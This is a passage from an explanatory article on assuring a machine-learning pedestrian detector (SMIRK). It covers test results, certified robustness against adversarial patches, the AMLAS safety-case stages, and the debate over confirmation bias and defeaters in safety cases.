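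The complete system did better than the single-image results might suggest. It started to brake in all 25 main scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 m or 20 m from the car.

A carmaker with a similar detector could prove properties of the ordinary code around it, such as the calculation of the time to collision, but should not claim a certificate for the detector itself. The carmaker would have to test the detector on real roads with the production camera, set a separate limit on misses for each type of pedestrian, and add construction workers to the training data for both the network and the monitor. Until it has evidence for night, rain and crowds, it should exclude these conditions from the ODD and check that the system switches off in them.

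Attacks need separate tests, for example with patterns printed on clothing. Certificates against patches exist for classifiers but weaken as the patch grows. *CrossCert* (2024) reports that the share of ImageNet images with a certified correct answer falls from 61.9% for a patch covering 1% of the image to 54.6% for one covering 3%. A pattern on a coat could cover most of a nearby pedestrian. Any claim of protection against such attacks therefore remains unsupported, as does any claim about the rate of fatal failures.

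### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Borg and colleagues organised their evidence with AMLAS, a method from the University of York for the assurance of machine learning in autonomous systems. According to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the developer builds the safety case alongside the component, starting from the safety requirements for the whole system. Each of the six stages produces part of the argument. Robustness evidence would fit into them as follows:

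1. *Scope*: the hazards that the component can cause, and the decision about adversaries.
2. *Safety requirements*: the ODD, the perturbation set and the passing scores.
3. *Data*: separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. *Model learning*: the choice of training method, including any accuracy given up for certificates.
5. *Model verification*: certificates, attack results and tests on the final verification data.
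6. *Deployment*: tests of the complete product, with its monitor and converted weights.

A bad result can send the developer back to an earlier stage. If the verifier finds many counterexamples, for instance, the developer may have to collect more data or change the requirement. The whole process takes a lot of work. AMLAS calls for 34 separate documents, datasets and other items, and SMIRK's safety case was large even though its ODD was very narrow.

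### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Critics object that a safety case starts from the conclusion that the product is safe, so the developer collects supporting evidence and may overlook the rest. With SMIRK, for example, a team that only wants to meet the 7% limit could stop when it sees 3.2%, without checking which pedestrians the system missed.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives examples of faulty arguments about small drones. One is that a drone is safe because it has passed all standard tests, which ignores any failures in real conditions. Another is that it is safe because it has flown 100 times without a problem, but by the zero-failure rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% per flight.

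Defenders reply that the method can include a search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) compares this search to the search for hazards in a critical system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes defeaters that *rebut* a claim, by giving a reason to believe the opposite, from those that *undercut* it, by giving a reason to doubt it. A counterexample inside a certified set would rebut the claim of robustness, while a bug in the verifier would undercut it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

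*Assurance 2.0* also recommends *confirmation measures*, which take into account how well the evidence would fit the opposite claim. Suppose an assessor thinks a network is equally likely to be robust or not robust on some image, and an attack fails. If the attack finds only 20% of counterexamples, it would fail 80% of the time even on a network that is not robust, so the assessor's confidence in robustness should rise only from 50% to 56%. If the attack finds 95% of counterexamples, confidence should rise to 95%. Testers can estimate this detection rate by planting counterexamples in trial networks, though planted ones may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

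These replies work only if someone searches properly for doubts. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) find that defeaters remain ad hoc, inconsistently described and difficult to review, and propose a standard card for documenting each one. Cards make doubts easier to track but don't ensure that a team looks for those that would delay its own product. SMIRK's requirements and data plan went through two formal inspections, but all the reviewers came from organisations that took part in the project.

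The developer would still choose the evidence for each item on a fixed checklist, so a checklist would not remove the bias. A safety case at least states its claims openly enough for an outsider to challenge them. The developer should therefore set the passing scores before seeing any results, and pay outside reviewers to look for defeaters. A reviewer could have asked which types of pedestrian SMIRK missed, and found the problem with construction workers in the test results.
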